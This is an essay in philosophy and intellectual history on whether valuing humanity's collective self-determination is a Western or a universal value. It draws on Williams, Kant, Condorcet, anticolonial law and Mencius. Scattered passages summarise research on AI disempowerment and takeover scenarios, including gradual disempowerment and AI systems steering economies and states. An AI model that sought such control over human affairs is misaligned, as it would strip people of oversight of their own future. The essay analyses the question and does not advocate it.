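# Cross-Cultural Variation in Valuing Collective Human Self-Determination

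## What collective human self-determination means and how it could be parochial

Collective human self-determination, or self-authorship, means that humanity as a whole decides its own future, through its own members. Many people think this matters even if someone else could give humanity a better future than it would make for itself. This view may be particular to the modern West, or it may be one that people in many cultures hold and would keep after thinking it through.

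The benevolent outsider case is a thought experiment that isolates the attitude. In it, a good and competent non-human ruler steers humanity's future, with results at least as good as people would achieve. People live long and peaceful lives, but they no longer decide where their civilisation is going. The philosopher Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, imagined a version with aliens who are kindly, reasonable and far more experienced than humans at running peaceable societies. Experience has taught them that they need to run those societies, because too much self-assertion by a species proves destabilising. So they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expected humans to split into "collaborators" and "resisters", and guessed that the utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, would collaborate.

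The resisters could have different reasons. Williams's was loyalty to the species. He thought people already act on it in ordinary life, as when they hear only that there are human beings in a burning building and send help without asking what those human beings are like. A second reason comes from the republican theory of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has developed. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) explains it with Pettit's image of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. However kind the rider is, the horse is not free, because the rider can pull the bridle at any moment. This objection applies to any unchecked master, so a republican would resist a good human emperor as firmly as a good alien, while someone moved by species loyalty might live contentedly under the emperor. Other people would object only because they expect unchecked rulers to turn bad, so they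 would have no objection left if they accepted the terms of the case.

Many people might not object at all. Luck points out that anyone who wants God to exist wants an agent who could interfere in human choices at will and whom nobody could remove, so they must reject some step in the republican argument. He proposes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with being stopped for the right reasons. To support this, he imagines a friendly AI stepping in when a decadent future humanity is about to destroy every other civilisation. The example is persuasive about preventing atrocities, but less so about intervening in a future where people would have managed decently on their own.

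### What the term covers

Collective self-determination is distinct from individual autonomy, which *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life without external control. An outsider could leave everyone free to choose a trade, a spouse and a religion while deciding the direction of civilisation. Conversely, a human tyranny can deny nearly all its subjects autonomy without giving anyone outside the species control of humanity's future.

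National independence is also different from collective human self-determination. Amartya Sen (1999) recalls in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that the British, while refusing to give up India, expressed anxiety about whether Indians could govern themselves. That is very close to an outsider's reasoning, and Indians lost control of their country under it, but they lost it to other humans. A world state with human rulers would likewise end national independence but preserve collective human self-determination. Williams compares his resisters to Basque separatists, which helps explain how they feel. The comparison also complicates his story, because his aliens take away customs as well as power and some resisters may object only to losing their customs. A clean test of whether people value self-determination therefore has to leave customs unchanged.

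Collective human self-determination does not mean democracy either. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether that influence comes through democratic consultation or the whims of a single human dictator. Humanity under a human dictator is therefore not disenfranchised. One could object, with some force, that one person deciding is hardly humanity deciding. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to handle this objection in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it is always relative to who has it and at what level. Under a world dictator, most people have lost control but some human still has it, so the objection is about how humans share power among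 themselves.

People hand over decisions all the time, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. An outsider whom people could dismiss would be more like an employee, but in the benevolent outsider case they cannot dismiss it.

### Who decides, and whether humans decide at all

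The comparison of cultures depends on separating the question of who among humans decides from the question of whether humans decide at all. A tradition can hold that a king should decide and still hold that only a human should rule.

The Western canon itself includes a story of non-human rule. In Plato's *Laws* (translation of 1926), the main speaker describes the age of the god Cronos, who knew that no human can hold unchecked power over all human affairs without becoming proud and unjust. So he made daemons, beings of a nobler race, kings over the cities, just as people rule sheep and goats rather than letting goats rule goats. The daemons supplied peace and justice, and humans were happy. The speaker concludes that people should now obey reason, the immortal element within them, in the form of law. Nobody in the dialogue protests that humans had lost something by being ruled like a herd.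 However, the myth is told to support the rule of law and is not evidence that Athenians wanted daemons back.

Non-human rule also doesn't require a single ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which many AI systems, none of them in charge, make most of the decisions in economies and states.

| | Human rulers | Non-human rulers |
|---|---|---|
| **Few rule** | Ashoka, the Indian emperor of the third century BC whom Sen cites for his tolerance | The daemons of the age of Cronos, in Plato |
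| **Many rule** | The voters of India after independence | AI systems spread through economies and states, in Kulveit and colleagues |

People's acceptance of an Ashoka is evidence of how they view a move from the bottom of the left-hand column to the top. It does not by itself show how they would view a move to the right, to a non-human ruler, because that depends on why they accept him. A wiser non-human would seem to have a better claim to rule if they obey the emperor simply because he is wise, but no claim if they obey him because he is like a father to them or shares their ancestors. Readers of any tradition that favours kings therefore have to ask why people thought kings should rule.

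The table also omits the possibility that nobody decides. Chin and colleagues observe that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, merely because AI disrupts the means by which people reach their goals. Asking people who object to the outsider whether they also object to nobody deciding would show whether they care about humans being in charge or only about others not being in charge.

### Valued for itself or for what it brings

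Something has intrinsic value if people value it for itself, and instrumental value if they value it for what it brings, such as protection from bad rulers. Sen finds both in democracy. He thinks taking part in political life is a good part of a human life, and that being shut out of it is a deprivation even for people who are well fed. Democracy also has instrumental value because it protects people. Sen's best-known evidence is that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He contrasts this with China's famine of 1958–61, in which nearly 30 million people died while the policies behind it went uncorrected for three years.

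The benevolent outsider case removes the instrumental reason by assumption, since this ruler would see a famine coming. Any remaining objection should then rest on intrinsic value. But people may not believe the assumption, and so may still object out of distrust. Another difficulty is that Sen gives democracy a third role, which he calls constructive, in which people find out what they need and value partly by arguing about it in public. If he is right, the outsider cannot simply look up what people want and supply it, because some of their wants do not exist until they have had the argument. "Results at least as good" then has a clear meaning for health, peace and knowledge, but a much less clear one for what people would have come to care about by talking to one another.

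Sen is writing about democracy, so the intrinsic value he describes lies in ordinary people taking part. A human king denies them that as much as an alien ruler would. The claim that it is intrinsically valuable for humans to decide, even when most humans have no say, would need a separate defence. The obvious candidate is species loyalty of the kind Williams describes.

### What "parochial" might mean

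In the full sense of the word, a value is parochial if people hold it only because of the culture they grew up in and would be likely to give it up if they saw the alternatives clearly. Critics often use the word to make a weaker charge.

People who call collective self-determination parochial may mean that the idea arose in one place. Sen's essay *Democracy And Its Global Roots* addresses this charge as it applies to democracy, whose roots are said to lie only in a distinctively Western line of thought. Sen replies that the charge looks plausible only to those who reduce democracy to voting and forget public discussion.

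Or they may mean that only some cultures hold the value now. The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought the West's sense of individualism and its tradition of rights were "unique among civilized societies". Sen quotes this claim in order to disagree with it.

The most serious charge against the value is that the people who hold it would give it up on reflection. Opponents of "speciesism", especially the philosopher Peter Singer, make a similar charge against favouring humans, arguing that "because it's human" is no better a reason than "because he's white". In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves soon turned to false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who favour humans do not seem to rely on any further claim that inquiry could disprove. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams's conclusions against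 Singer and against Julian Savulescu, who had objected, among other things, that species membership is arbitrary. Williams ends with the question "Which side are you on?", which his critics will see as an admission that he has run out of reasons. He at least shows that a person can consider the alternative carefully and still favour humans, but it remains open whether people raised elsewhere would do the same.

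None of these charges entails another. An idea with a single origin can spread widely. On Sen's account, democracy took shape in ancient Greece, and by the end of the twentieth century Botswana was practising it and South Koreans had struggled for it. An idea with a single origin can also survive reflection, as the germ theory of disease has done everywhere since it came out of European laboratories. Narrow spread does not show that a value would fail on reflection. Few countries let women vote in 1900, and Swiss women could not do so until the 1970s, but it hardly follows that the early supporters would have changed their minds with more thought. Nor does narrow spread establish a single origin, since a value that one culture holds today might be the last remnant of something once common. Finally, a belief can fail on reflection even if it is widespread and arose in many places. As Williams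 notes, almost everyone in Renaissance Europe thought that humans stood at the centre of the universe, and peoples elsewhere had independently placed themselves at the centre of the world.

Sen's test for a universal value bears most directly on the charge about reflection. He counts a value as universal if people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable, including people who have not yet considered it properly. He does not require everyone's consent, which even motherhood would not get. His test therefore depends on what people would think under better conditions, and philosophers have developed theories of idealised reflection to specify those conditions.

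### Why the question is live

Kulveit and colleagues argue that something like the non-human ruler in Plato's and Williams's stories could arrive without anyone planning it. In their account, economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If AI does the work instead, people would lose much of their influence over these systems. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. The loss of influence in one system would also spread to others, as companies use economic power to get favourable laws and use those laws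 to gain more economic power. Eventually people would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI staged a coup.

The milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, is close to the benevolent outsider case. Humans stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through capital ownership or a universal basic income, but their share in economic decisions shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its choosing, but someone who cares only about living well has no reason to agree.

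Bales distinguishes three ways AI might disempower people. Domination is illegitimate power over them, incapacitation is the loss of their power to build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence described above. The benevolent outsider disenfranchises people without incapacitating them. Whether it also dominates them depends on whether its power is illegitimate, which is part of the dispute. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such AI speculative. He mostly sets aside whether disempowerment would be bad, which is the question on which cultures might differ. He remarks only that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

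### What each kind of evidence can reveal

A Confucian or Buddhist classic can show why a thinker accepted or rejected a certain kind of ruler, and so whether they would also have accepted a non-human one. But the classics were written by a small, literate minority, and later readers choose which passages to quote. Sen remarks that anyone who dismissed democracy in Asia because some Asian writings emphasize discipline would also have to dismiss it in Europe because of Plato and Aquinas. A text also can't show how many people agreed with it, or what its author would have said after hearing from other traditions.

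Surveys reach ordinary people in many countries at once, but respondents answer quickly, without much information or argument. Questions about "a strong leader" also concern human rulers. Surveys about AI come closer to rule by an outsider, but a respondent who rejects rule by AI may simply doubt that the AI would be a good ruler.

An Indian government suspended civil rights in the mid-1970s and then called an election. One of the poorest electorates in the world voted it out, which is strong evidence against the idea that poor people care only about material needs. But the result can't distinguish the wish to have a say from the fear of what an unchecked government would do next. Because every candidate was human, it also doesn't show whether voters cared about being governed by humans.

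Experiments are the best way to separate the intrinsic value of choosing from its instrumental value because, unlike elections, they can hold the outcome fixed and change only who chooses it. But laboratory participants usually control a small personal choice, not the course of history. Research on AI has the same gap in scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, but privacy rules confine it to single chat transcripts. It can therefore detect when a person is losing control of their own judgement, but not whether humanity as a whole is losing control of its future.

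## Where the idea of humanity making its own future came from

The case that the ideal is modern and European begins with two late eighteenth-century works, one German and one French. Both treat history as a single process shared by the whole human species and argue that people should use their own reason to shape their future.

### Kant and Condorcet

Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), assumed that nature does nothing in vain, so every natural capacity of a creature must eventually develop in full. He argued that human reason needs more trial, practice and instruction than a single lifetime allows, so it can develop fully only in the species. Nature also gave humans reason and free will but few physical advantages, with hands instead of a bull's horns or a lion's claws. Kant inferred that nature wanted humans to produce everything beyond their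 animal existence by themselves, from food and shelter to insight and even goodness of heart, and to have only themselves to thank for any happiness they achieved. He thought it was as if nature cared more about their rational self-esteem than about their well-being.

That comes close to a verdict on the benevolent outsider case, since happiness supplied by someone else would defeat nature's purpose. Kant imagined such happiness as the life of shepherds in Arcadia, the idyllic countryside of ancient poetry, who live in harmony and mutual affection. He thought their talents would stay hidden and that, though as good-natured as their sheep, they would be worth hardly more. The speaker in Plato's *Laws* had seen no such loss in the happy human herd ruled by daemons.

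Kant's remarks about government complicate this. He thought people abuse their freedom unless a master forces them to obey laws that hold for everyone. But the master must also be human, and so he needs a master too. Kant wrote that nobody can build anything perfectly straight from wood as crooked as humanity. A just and competent non-human ruler would solve this problem. Kant did not consider one, although he speculated in a footnote about the inhabitants of other planets and pictured them as neighbours among whom humans might claim a decent rank. His argument about masters therefore shows only that good ones are scarce. His reason for rejecting a good one has to come from his earlier claim that humans should have only themselves to thank.

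In Kant's account, humans do not fully direct their own history. They have no common plan. Vanity, greed and the lust for power set them against one another, and the damage eventually drives them to form states under law, and then drives those states into a league. Kant attributed the plan behind this process to Nature, "or, better," to Providence, which gave humanity the task of making itself. He offered the plan as a guiding thread for reading history and did not claim to have found it by studying the past.

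Kant's historical support runs from Greece through Rome to the Europe of his own day, which he expected to "give law, eventually, to all the others". He thought the history of any other people could begin only when they came into contact with the learned public that had started in Greece, so his method can't show whether the ideal existed elsewhere.

The French mathematician and politician Condorcet, in *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), based his predictions about humanity's future on scientific regularity instead of Providence. He argued that constant laws govern nature and that there is no reason to think human faculties are an exception, so a philosopher can project the future of the species from its past. He expected inequality between nations to disappear, equality within each nation to grow, and human beings to improve. One day, he wrote, the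 sun would shine only on free nations, with "no other master than their reason". At the end of the book he pictured the human race freed from its chains and from the rule of chance.

Condorcet objected even to kind masters. He wanted schooling to end every sort of dependence, forced or voluntary, and to free people from blind confidence in those who look after their interests. He also expected peoples to take back the right to decide how their own lives and wealth were used, and then to come to see war as a crime.

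Yet Condorcet cast Europeans as everyone else's teachers. He condemned their monopolies and treachery in Africa and Asia, expected the whole New World to become independent soon, and thought Europeans would come to respect the independence they had violated elsewhere. But he also thought some peoples were only waiting for Europe to give them the means of civilisation, while others might dwindle and vanish. In the East, he claimed, reason had not yet freed the people. In his account, the ideal began in Europe and would spread to everyone. He offered almost no evidence of what Asians or Africans themselves thought about being governed, so his claim that the ideal began in Europe rests largely on his confidence in the French and American revolutions.

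### When people began to speak of making history

People had founded cities and written laws long before 1784. *Blumenberg, Worldmaking, and Belatedness* (Fernández, 2021) cites the German historian Reinhart Koselleck on the "makeability of history". Koselleck accepted that people had always planned ahead, but he thought that applying planning to history as a whole was new.

His evidence comes from the German language. Until about 1780, German speakers told histories in the plural, each of something in particular, such as an empire or a doctrine. They also spoke of the history that God had set in motion with humanity, but they had no history with humanity as its subject. Then writers began to use "history" in the singular, without saying what it was a history of. When a scholar told Frederick the Great that he was busy with "history" in this sense, the king asked whether that was the same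 as *Historie*, the familiar word for historical knowledge. In 1798 the philosopher Schelling wrote that man has a history because he produces it. In 1822 a publisher still put "so to say" before "make history".

Koselleck connected the new word with a new expectation that the future was open. Until the mid-seventeenth century, Christians expected the Last Judgment to end history, and statesmen could forecast from past cases because they expected nothing fundamentally new to happen before the Judgment. Science and technology later made an open future believable, but Koselleck did not conclude that people had gained control of it. He argued that plans and outcomes always diverge, and that political activists have often reassured themselves by claiming to know where history is going.

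People can care about something without having a set expression for it, so the lack of a phrase is only weak evidence that the attitude was missing. Koselleck's study of "making history" used only German sources, so it cannot show what speakers of Chinese or Yoruba were able to think. But it dates fairly convincingly a change in Europe, when some people who had thought only about how to manage a realm began to think about steering the history of the world.

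### Self-assertion against an unlimited God

Scholars disagree about why Europeans made this change. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress is a secular version of Christian hope. Ancient thinkers saw cycles of growth and decline, whereas Jews and Christians expected a single history with a final end. Löwith thought that Condorcet and his successors had kept this second pattern but dropped the religion. Blumenberg (1966) replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* that believers expected the Last Judgment to come from outside history, while progress comes from what people do. He also argued that for most of the Christian era people feared the end more than they hoped for it, which gave them little reason to build anything. Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to the seventeenth century, when scientists stopped treating Aristotle as the final authority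 and artists stopped treating ancient works as permanent models.

Blumenberg's own explanation starts from a crisis in theology. Late medieval thinkers, notably William of Ockham, stressed that God's power has no limits. If God can create or destroy anything because he wills it, people can no longer read the world as a rational order that had to be as it is. They cannot rely on the next world either, because God gives his grace to whomever he chooses and nobody can earn it. People could only find out by experiment what they could build for their own security in this world, even if there were no God. Blumenberg called this self-assertion. He held that wherever God's power falls short, humans can and must take power over history. Fernández links the argument to Blumenberg's reading of Kant, in which human creativity is needed because nature left the world unfinished.

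On either account, the idea grew out of the particular history of Latin Christendom, whether modern Europeans inherited it or formed it in reaction. That supports the charge that the idea has a single origin only if no other history could have produced it. One test would be whether people in other traditions that stressed God's unlimited power, as some Islamic theologians did, responded similarly. Self-assertion is also a looser idea than collective self-determination, since someone can want humans to conquer disease by their own efforts without caring who governs them.

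Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-born philosopher who worked in Paris, made the most sweeping claim for a European exception. In *The Greek Polis and the Creation of Democracy* (1983), he argued that people everywhere create their own laws and institutions but almost everywhere credit them to gods, ancestors or nature. He called this heteronomy. In an autonomous society, people know that they made their laws and keep asking whether those laws are good. Castoriadis thought autonomy had emerged only in ancient Greece and, from the end of the Middle Ages, in Western Europe. Part of his evidence was that Athenian decrees opened by stating that the council and the people had so decided, and that Greek thinkers argued over whether laws exist by nature or by convention.

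Athens supports Castoriadis's argument less clearly than he needed. When Cleisthenes divided the citizens into ten new tribes around 508 BC, he sent a list of heroes to Delphi and named the tribes after the ten that Apollo's priestess picked. Kant's essay would also fail a strict test, since Nature sets the goal in it. Castoriadis could reply that Athenians and modern Europeans did in practice argue about their laws and change them, whatever they said about gods. But then he would have to consider what people did in other societies too, and not only their official stories about ancestors.

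### Deciding together outside Europe

Sen's *Democracy and Its Global Roots* collects examples of public reasoning. The emperor Ashoka sponsored a large Buddhist council to settle disputes and tried to set rules for courteous argument. In Japan in 604, Prince Shotoku issued a seventeen-article constitution that instructed officials to discuss important matters with many people instead of deciding alone. Sen also cites Nelson Mandela's boyhood memory of meetings at the regent's house, where anyone who wished to speak could do so, though Mandela added that this equality covered only men.

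These cases refute the claim that only Europeans reasoned in public about shared affairs. They are weaker evidence that people thought of their institutions as theirs to change. Ashoka and Shotoku set the terms of discussion from above, and a ruler can consult widely to reach better decisions without thinking his subjects are entitled to make them.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu described something closer to self-rule in *Democracy and Consensus in African Traditional Politics* (1995). Among the Ashanti, he wrote, the adults of each lineage chose a head by consensus, and the heads sat with the chief on a town council that also decided by consensus. Representatives used the same method at higher levels, up to the kingdom. Councillors kept talking until those who still disagreed were willing to go along with the decision. Wiredu thought this gave each representative a real part in every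 decision, whereas under majority rule the majority can outvote the minority.

Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze, a Nigerian philosopher, replied that Wiredu's account of the system was too secular. Ashanti chiefs drew authority from their link to the ancestors, and Eze doubted that good arguments alone explained why people accepted a council's decisions. If Eze is right, Castoriadis could call the system heteronomous. But living people still had to work out what to do about a land dispute or a war, and they removed chiefs who ruled badly. An Ashanti councillor could therefore have believed both that the chief's authority came from the ancestors and that the decision belonged to him and his colleagues.

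In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow went further and argued that people in many places have deliberately changed the whole form of their society. Their best examples were observed directly. On the North American Plains, peoples such as the Cheyenne and Lakota appointed a police force for the buffalo hunt that could whip offenders and destroy their property, and disbanded it when the season ended. People who lived under something like a state for only part of the year can hardly have thought that no other arrangement was possible. Graeber and Wengrow also discuss the Mexican city of Teotihuacan, where around AD 300 the inhabitants stopped building great pyramids and instead built solid stone housing for most of the population.

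Graeber and Wengrow's boldest claim is that Native American criticism of Europe helped to provoke Europe's own debates about freedom. In 1703 the French traveller Lahontan published dialogues with a Native American critic of Europe, whom he modelled on the Wendat statesman Kondiaronk. Graeber and Wengrow argue that the dialogues preserve much of what Kondiaronk thought. The historian David Bell objected that European authors of the time often attributed their own criticisms to foreigners, and that the dialogues are largely Lahontan's invention. In a review of the book, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah questioned whether excavations of several ancient cities support as much self-government as Graeber and Wengrow find. Wengrow defended their reading of the evidence in a published reply.

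The objections most weaken the claims about Kondiaronk and about cities that left no readable records. A new building programme at Teotihuacan might equally have come from a council, a revolt or a king with new ideas. The evidence about the Plains police is harder to dismiss, because observers recorded the practice and Plains people themselves could describe it.

Europeans, for their part, defended heteronomy for centuries. James I of England told Parliament in 1610 that kings are justly called gods. Two years after Condorcet's *Sketch* appeared, the Savoyard diplomat Joseph de Maistre argued in *Considerations on France* (1797) that no true constitution comes from deliberation and that the revolutionaries were tools in God's hands. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the proposition that the pope should reconcile himself with progress, liberalism and modern civilisation. Even the liberal John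 Stuart Mill made an exception to self-government, writing in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. Mill, who spent most of his working life at the East India Company, was defending rule by a benevolent outsider, though a human one.

The ideal of humanity making its own future was never simply the outlook of "the West". A historian who contrasts Kant with an Asian defence of kingship is comparing a European dissenter with an Asian establishment, and could reach the opposite conclusion by contrasting Maistre with the Ashanti council.

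### The anticolonial claim

People under colonial rule had to respond to Mill's argument in practice. On 14 December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, which 43 African and Asian states had sponsored. Eighty-nine states voted for it, none voted against, and nine abstained: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Assembly declared that all peoples have the right to self-determination. It added that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

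That clause rejects the usual argument for benevolent guardians, that they should stay until their wards are ready. The word "pretext" implies that the guardians were not sincere, and the delegates had good reason to think so. But the clause does not settle whether a people should accept foreign rulers who really would govern better, because the delegates were not considering that question.

Both human rights covenants that the Assembly adopted in 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, open with the same right. Under their common Article 1, all peoples freely determine their political status, pursue their own development, and may freely dispose of their natural wealth. Condorcet had described free peoples claiming a similar right over their blood and treasure. Governments that supported the right abroad were sometimes wary of applying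 it at home. When India joined the covenants, it declared that the article applies only to peoples under foreign domination and not to sections of a people within an independent state.

According to one reading of this record, colonised peoples borrowed a Western idea and used it against the West. Much of the wording supports this reading. Ho Chi Minh opened Vietnam's declaration of independence in 1945 with lines from the American Declaration of Independence, then cited the French Declaration of the Rights of Man. Many independence leaders had also studied in London, Paris or the United States.

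The other reading is that they already had the demand and restated it in the legal language that the great powers recognised. If so, we would expect people to have resisted foreign rule before they knew that language, and their version of the right to differ from the one the great powers offered. The first prediction holds widely. The Ashanti, for instance, fought a series of wars against the British from the 1820s to 1900, and their resistance did not depend on Kant's ideas. The political theorist Adom Getachew provides evidence for the second in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019). She argues that Woodrow Wilson and the South African statesman Jan Smuts shaped self-determination after the First World War to preserve racial hierarchy, and that Black Atlantic thinkers such as Kwame Nkrumah and Eric Williams then remade it. These thinkers described empire as a form of enslavement, which would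 be wrong even under a kind governor. They also thought formal independence would leave new states at the mercy of stronger ones, so they tried to build federations in Africa and the Caribbean. In the 1970s their successors demanded a New International Economic Order.

Neither reading explains everything. The Ashanti resisted British rule, but their kings had conquered neighbours and did not claim that every people has a right to rule itself. That universal claim is closer to Condorcet's thinking. Yet the colonial powers had not been promoting it, and most of them abstained when the Assembly adopted it. Most likely, the idea combined an old and widespread refusal of foreign rule with European language about universal rights, and Asians, Africans and Caribbeans did much of the work of making the right universal in law.

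### From peoples to humanity

In each of these claims, a people rejected rule by other humans. Nkrumah's objection to domination could extend to a non-human ruler, much as the republican objection does, but he was speaking for Ghana and Africa. The idea of humanity as a political subject has a separate history.

Koselleck traced the idea's European beginnings to several changes after 1492. Ocean voyages showed Europeans that the earth is finite and full of peoples not mentioned in the Bible. The Reformation then divided Christians so badly that they could no longer sort everyone into Christian and heathen, and political theorists gradually stopped treating God as an actor. "Humanity" was an awkward replacement because everyone belongs to it, so anyone can claim to speak in its name and cast opponents as enemies of the human race.

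International law first treated humanity mainly as an owner of property. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that states treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, so that the countries with the best technology could not just take its minerals. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970. Under the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982, mankind as a whole holds the rights to those minerals, and an International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. The Authority's members are the parties to the convention, nearly all of them states, so governments manage humanity's property much as trustees manage a child's.

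China's leaders have promoted a formula with a wider scope, the "community with a shared future for mankind". Hu Jintao included it in his report to the Communist Party congress of 2012. Xi Jinping then made it a theme of his foreign policy, and in 2018 the National People's Congress wrote it into the preamble of the constitution. The Chinese word translated as "future", *mingyun*, ordinarily means fate or destiny, and official translators at first wrote "common destiny". People can share a fate without having any say in it, but in a 2017 speech at the United Nations in Geneva, Xi said that all countries should jointly shape the future of the world, and he put sovereign equality first among the principles for doing so. He was claiming that humans should decide humanity's future together, but he meant that governments should do the deciding.

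## Confucian acceptance of benevolent rule

Confucianism seems the major tradition most likely to accept rule by a benevolent outsider. Its thinkers have taught for more than two thousand years that government exists for the people's good, a doctrine called minben, or "the people as the root". Before the late nineteenth century, almost none of them concluded from this that the people should govern. They had several reasons for accepting kings, but only some of those reasons would also support a nonhuman ruler.

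### The people as a sign of Heaven's approval

Minben drew on an older idea, the Mandate of Heaven, which began as a justification for conquest. Around 1045 BC the Zhou, a people from the western edge of the Shang kingdom in northern China, overthrew the Shang king and said that Heaven, their high god, had withdrawn its mandate from him because he was a tyrant. In an annotated translation of the *Mencius*, Eno (2016) points out that the Zhou themselves wrote the histories that portray him as a monster. But by the same reasoning, Heaven could also withdraw the mandate from the Zhou if they ruled badly.

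Mencius (about 380 to 300 BC), the most influential of Confucius's followers, developed this claim into a theory of government when the Zhou kings had lost their power and rival states were fighting over their territory. In passage 1B8 of the *Mencius*, the king of Qi asks whether a subject may kill his ruler, as the Zhou founder had killed the last Shang king. Mencius answers that a man who violates humanity and righteousness is an outcast, so killing the Shang king was the execution of an outcast rather than of a ruler.

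Passage 5A5 (in the Chinese Text Project's *Wan Zhang I*) deals with how a ruler gets the mandate. A disciple asks whether the legendary king Yao gave his throne to Shun, a former farmer. Mencius replies that no king can give the throne away and that Heaven gave it to Shun. Heaven doesn't speak, he says, so it showed its choice through events. Yao had Shun preside over the sacrifices, and the spirits were pleased. He put Shun in charge of public affairs, and the people were content. After Yao died, Shun withdrew to make way for Yao's son, but the princes came to Shun's court, people brought him their lawsuits, and singers sang about him. He took the throne only after this. Mencius adds that moving into Yao's palace and putting pressure on the son would have been usurpation. He ends with a line from an older text: "Heaven sees according as my people see."

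Although the story resembles an election, Heaven chooses the king, and the people's behaviour is only evidence of its choice. In the next passage, people turn to the son of the late king Yu instead of Yu's minister, and Mencius concludes that this time Heaven wanted the throne to pass from father to son. The people could not put forward a candidate either. Mencius explains that Confucius never became king because no reigning king had presented him to Heaven.

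Mencius gave public opinion a similar role in everyday government. In passage 1B7 he advises the king of Qi not to appoint a minister just because courtiers praise him. If everyone in the state praises the man, the king should investigate, and appoint him only if he finds they are right.

Passage 7B14 contains Mencius's most famous statement of minben. He says the people matter most, then the altars to the spirits of earth and grain, and the ruler least. A lord who endangers the altars should be replaced. The altars should be replaced too if droughts or floods come even though people have made their sacrifices correctly and on time, which Eno reads as a rebuke to the spirits. In passage 5B9, Mencius says that ministers from a lord's own family should remove him if he has serious faults and ignores their repeated warnings. The philosopher Justin Tiwald argued in *A Right of Rebellion in the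 Mengzi?* (2008) that Mencius gave ordinary people no right to rebel and left the removal of tyrants to people of high standing.

### Good government without the people's control

In passage 1A7, Mencius tells the king of Qi what the people's good requires. The king should make sure that households have mulberry trees, so that people over fifty can wear silk, and enough animals for those over seventy to eat meat. The state should not take farmers from their fields in the growing season, and village schools should teach respect for elders. Mencius argues that people without a secure living cannot keep their hearts steady and so drift into crime, and that a ruler who lets this happen and then punishes them has trapped them.

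Mencius did not include a say in government among the people's needs. In passage 7A13, he says that people under a true king move towards the good every day without knowing who is leading them. He meant this as praise, but it could equally describe life under the benevolent outsider. The human herd in Plato's myth, by contrast, presumably knew that daemons were in charge.

When Qi invaded the neighbouring state of Yan in 314 BC, the king of Qi asked Mencius whether to annex it. Mencius said he should do so only if the people of Yan would be pleased. They had met the army with food and drink, as if it had come to save them from a flood. Mencius recalled that when Tang, the founder of the Shang dynasty, campaigned in the east, tribes in the west complained that he had left them until last. When Qi's soldiers killed elders and destroyed ancestral temples, Mencius told the king to free his captives,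 settle on a new ruler with the people of Yan, and leave. Mencius had no objection to foreign rule if the people welcomed it, whereas the states that voted for Resolution 1514 in 1960 condemned it whether or not a people was prepared for independence.

This evidence is limited. Eno thinks the king may have lured Mencius into appearing to approve the invasion, and the followers who compiled the book had reasons to improve his answers. Yan had also belonged to the old Zhou kingdom, so its people shared many rites and stories with their conquerors.

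Still, these passages support a strong reading of Confucianism, in which people who live well, grow in virtue and willingly support their rulers lose nothing by having no part in choosing them or their policies. Its main weakness is that Mencius never considered the alternative. He compared good kings with bad ones, and nobody he debated proposed elections. The *Classic of Rites* describes a lost golden age, the Grand Union, in which the worthy and able held office. Max Junbo Tao, in Oxford Political Review's *A Reflection on the Confucian Utopian Vision of Society*, takes this to mean public election, but the Chinese phrase does not specify who chose them.

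### Modern Confucians on who should rule

Philosophers today use the same texts to defend both rule by the able and democracy. In *Confucian Justification of Leadership Democracy*, Jin (2021) calls the two camps meritocrats and Confucian democrats. The meritocrats accept the strong reading that legitimacy comes mainly from serving the people's welfare.

Daniel Bell's case for meritocracy in *The China Model* (2015) relies mostly on the failings of elections. He argues that voters are often poorly informed and that policies affect many people who cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations. Bell would keep elections for local government but select national leaders through examinations and long records of performance at lower levels. He admits that such a system may become corrupt or rigid and may be hard to justify to those outside it. For the last problem, he suggests a referendum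 in which people could choose to be governed by leaders they do not elect.

Tongdong Bai, who stays closer to Mencius, argues in *Against Political Equality* (2019) that people are good judges of whether they are satisfied with their lives, but often poor judges of which policies would satisfy them. Mencius thought everyone had the potential to become a sage, but Bai observes that few people become one, and that most are too busy earning a living to study public affairs. He therefore proposes an elected house to express what people want and a second house, with members selected for ability and virtue, to help decide how to achieve it.

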